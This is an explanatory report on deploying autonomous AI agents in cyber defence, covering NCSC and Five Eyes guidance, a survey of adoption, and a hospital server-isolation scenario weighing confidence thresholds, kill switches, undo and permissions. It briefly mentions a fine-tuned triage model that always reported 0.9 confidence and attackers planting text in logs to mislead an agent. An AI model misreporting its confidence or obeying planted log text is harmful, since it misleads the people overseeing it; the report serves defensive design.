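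Security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued joint advice in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents as suitable for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. It calls for evaluations designed for agents and lists security measures organisations should have in place before introducing an agent. The NCSC's summary, reprinted by New Business, advises organisations to start small. Information Security Buzz reports that resilience and reversibility should come before efficiency until standards and security tools improve.

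According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC also wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. An organisation that cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions should not deploy it.

The NCSC added interim advice in August after the summer's incidents. According to DIGIT, the first decision is how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes a range from agents that only make suggestions, through agents that need a person's approval for each step, to agents that act alone. The NCSC warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* lists controls outside the model, including managed access, sandboxing, logging and an emergency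 shutdown.

Most security teams still seem to be cautious. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports a survey published in October by Flashpoint, a company that sells threat intelligence:

| Use of agents in cyber defence | Share of teams, per cent |
|---|---|
| In active use | 25 |
| In a closed pilot | 20 |
| Considering adoption within 12 to 24 months | 35 |
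| No plans | 20 |

Palmer does not give the number of respondents or explain how Flashpoint chose them. With a random sample of 200 teams, the 25 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If Flashpoint surveyed its own customers, the figure could differ from the share among security teams in general by much more. The figure also includes teams whose agents only look up information or rank alerts, so the share whose agents change a live network, for example by blocking internet addresses, is probably below 25 per cent.

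Respondents worried about wrong decisions, data leaks, audits, regulation and cost. One said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes similar obstacles: technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust, insufficient governance and the risk of escalation. Better tuning and planning would mainly help with the technical weaknesses.

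### Isolating a hospital server at night

Suppose an agent is watching a hospital's network at two in the morning. An administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar address to the server that holds patients' medication records. A few minutes later, the server starts contacting other machines. This could be a ransomware attack or a contractor doing maintenance. Isolating the server would take seconds and could stop an attack from spreading, but nurses on every ward would lose access to the records.

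By Chismon's criteria, disconnecting the server is a poor first action to automate. Although this affects only one server, many people depend on it, and a mistake could harm patients. The network command is predictable, but its effect on other clinical software may not be. Reconnecting the server is easy, but a patient could already have missed a dose by then.

Griffin's confidence thresholds offer one way to handle such a decision. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, H the harm it would do if nobody isolated the server, and C the harm caused by isolating it. If isolation would prevent all of H, it is worthwhile when

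p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose H is 10. On a quiet night, when staff can manage with paper records, C might be 1, so the agent should isolate the server if p is above 10 per cent. During an emergency that depends on the server, C might be 6, which raises the threshold to 60 per cent. An agent that estimates p at 40 per cent should therefore isolate the server on the quiet night but not during the emergency.

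Tuning can improve the estimate of p. Better instructions could make the agent check the maintenance schedule and look at what the account did next. Fine-tuning could teach it what this kind of attack usually looks like. But a threshold works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and tuning can make that match worse. The fine-tuned triage model that always reported a confidence of 0.9 would have passed both thresholds whatever the evidence. An attacker could also distort the estimate by planting text in the logs. And the agent can't learn tonight's value of C from past incidents, so the hospital has to provide it.

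Planning can help the agent find a less disruptive action. The agent could disable the administrator's account and block the unfamiliar address, which would keep the records available, and then watch whether the suspicious connections stopped. This might fail if the attacker had another way in, which agents often overlooked in the investigation tests. Testing the response on a copy of the network first could take too long at night, when the attack may be spreading.

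The remaining requirements depend mostly on the hospital:

| Requirement | What tuning or planning can add | What the hospital has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | Better use of evidence | Maintenance schedules and past incidents with known outcomes |
| Audit trail | A clear statement of reasons | A record of the evidence, command and result that the agent cannot alter |
| Zero trust | Very little | A separate identity for the agent, with access only to the machines and commands it needs |
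| Kill switch | Nothing | A control outside the model and someone on duty to use it |
| Undo | A preference for reversible actions | A rehearsed way to reconnect the server, and paper records until then |
| Limited token costs | Smaller models and shorter prompts, though planning adds calls | A spending limit that does not stop an investigation halfway |
| Accountability | Nothing | A named person who answers for the agent's permissions |

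The kill switch and the undo function are less useful here than they seem. Griffin's kill switch stops pending actions within seconds, but isolating a server also takes seconds, so the command may have gone through before anyone reacts. The hospital could make the agent wait two minutes and alert the duty engineer, but that would also give a real attacker two more minutes. Undo is useful after a false alarm, but if the attack is real, reconnecting the server lets the attacker back in. The engineer therefore has to work out whether the attack is real before using undo, which is the same diagnosis the agent had difficulty making.

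Limiting the agent's permissions can prevent the worst mistakes even when its diagnosis is wrong. The hospital might let the agent isolate office computers on its own but require a person's approval for the medication server. The security tool that carries out the command would enforce this rule, so the agent couldn't bypass it even if it were mistaken or misled. This only works if an engineer with the authority to decide can be reached at any hour and can check the evidence quickly.

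If nobody is available, the hospital can approve the isolation in advance for certain kinds of evidence. The agent can then act within seconds, but the approval also applies on nights when the alarm is false. Whoever signed it would be responsible for the lost records, even though nobody made the decision that night.
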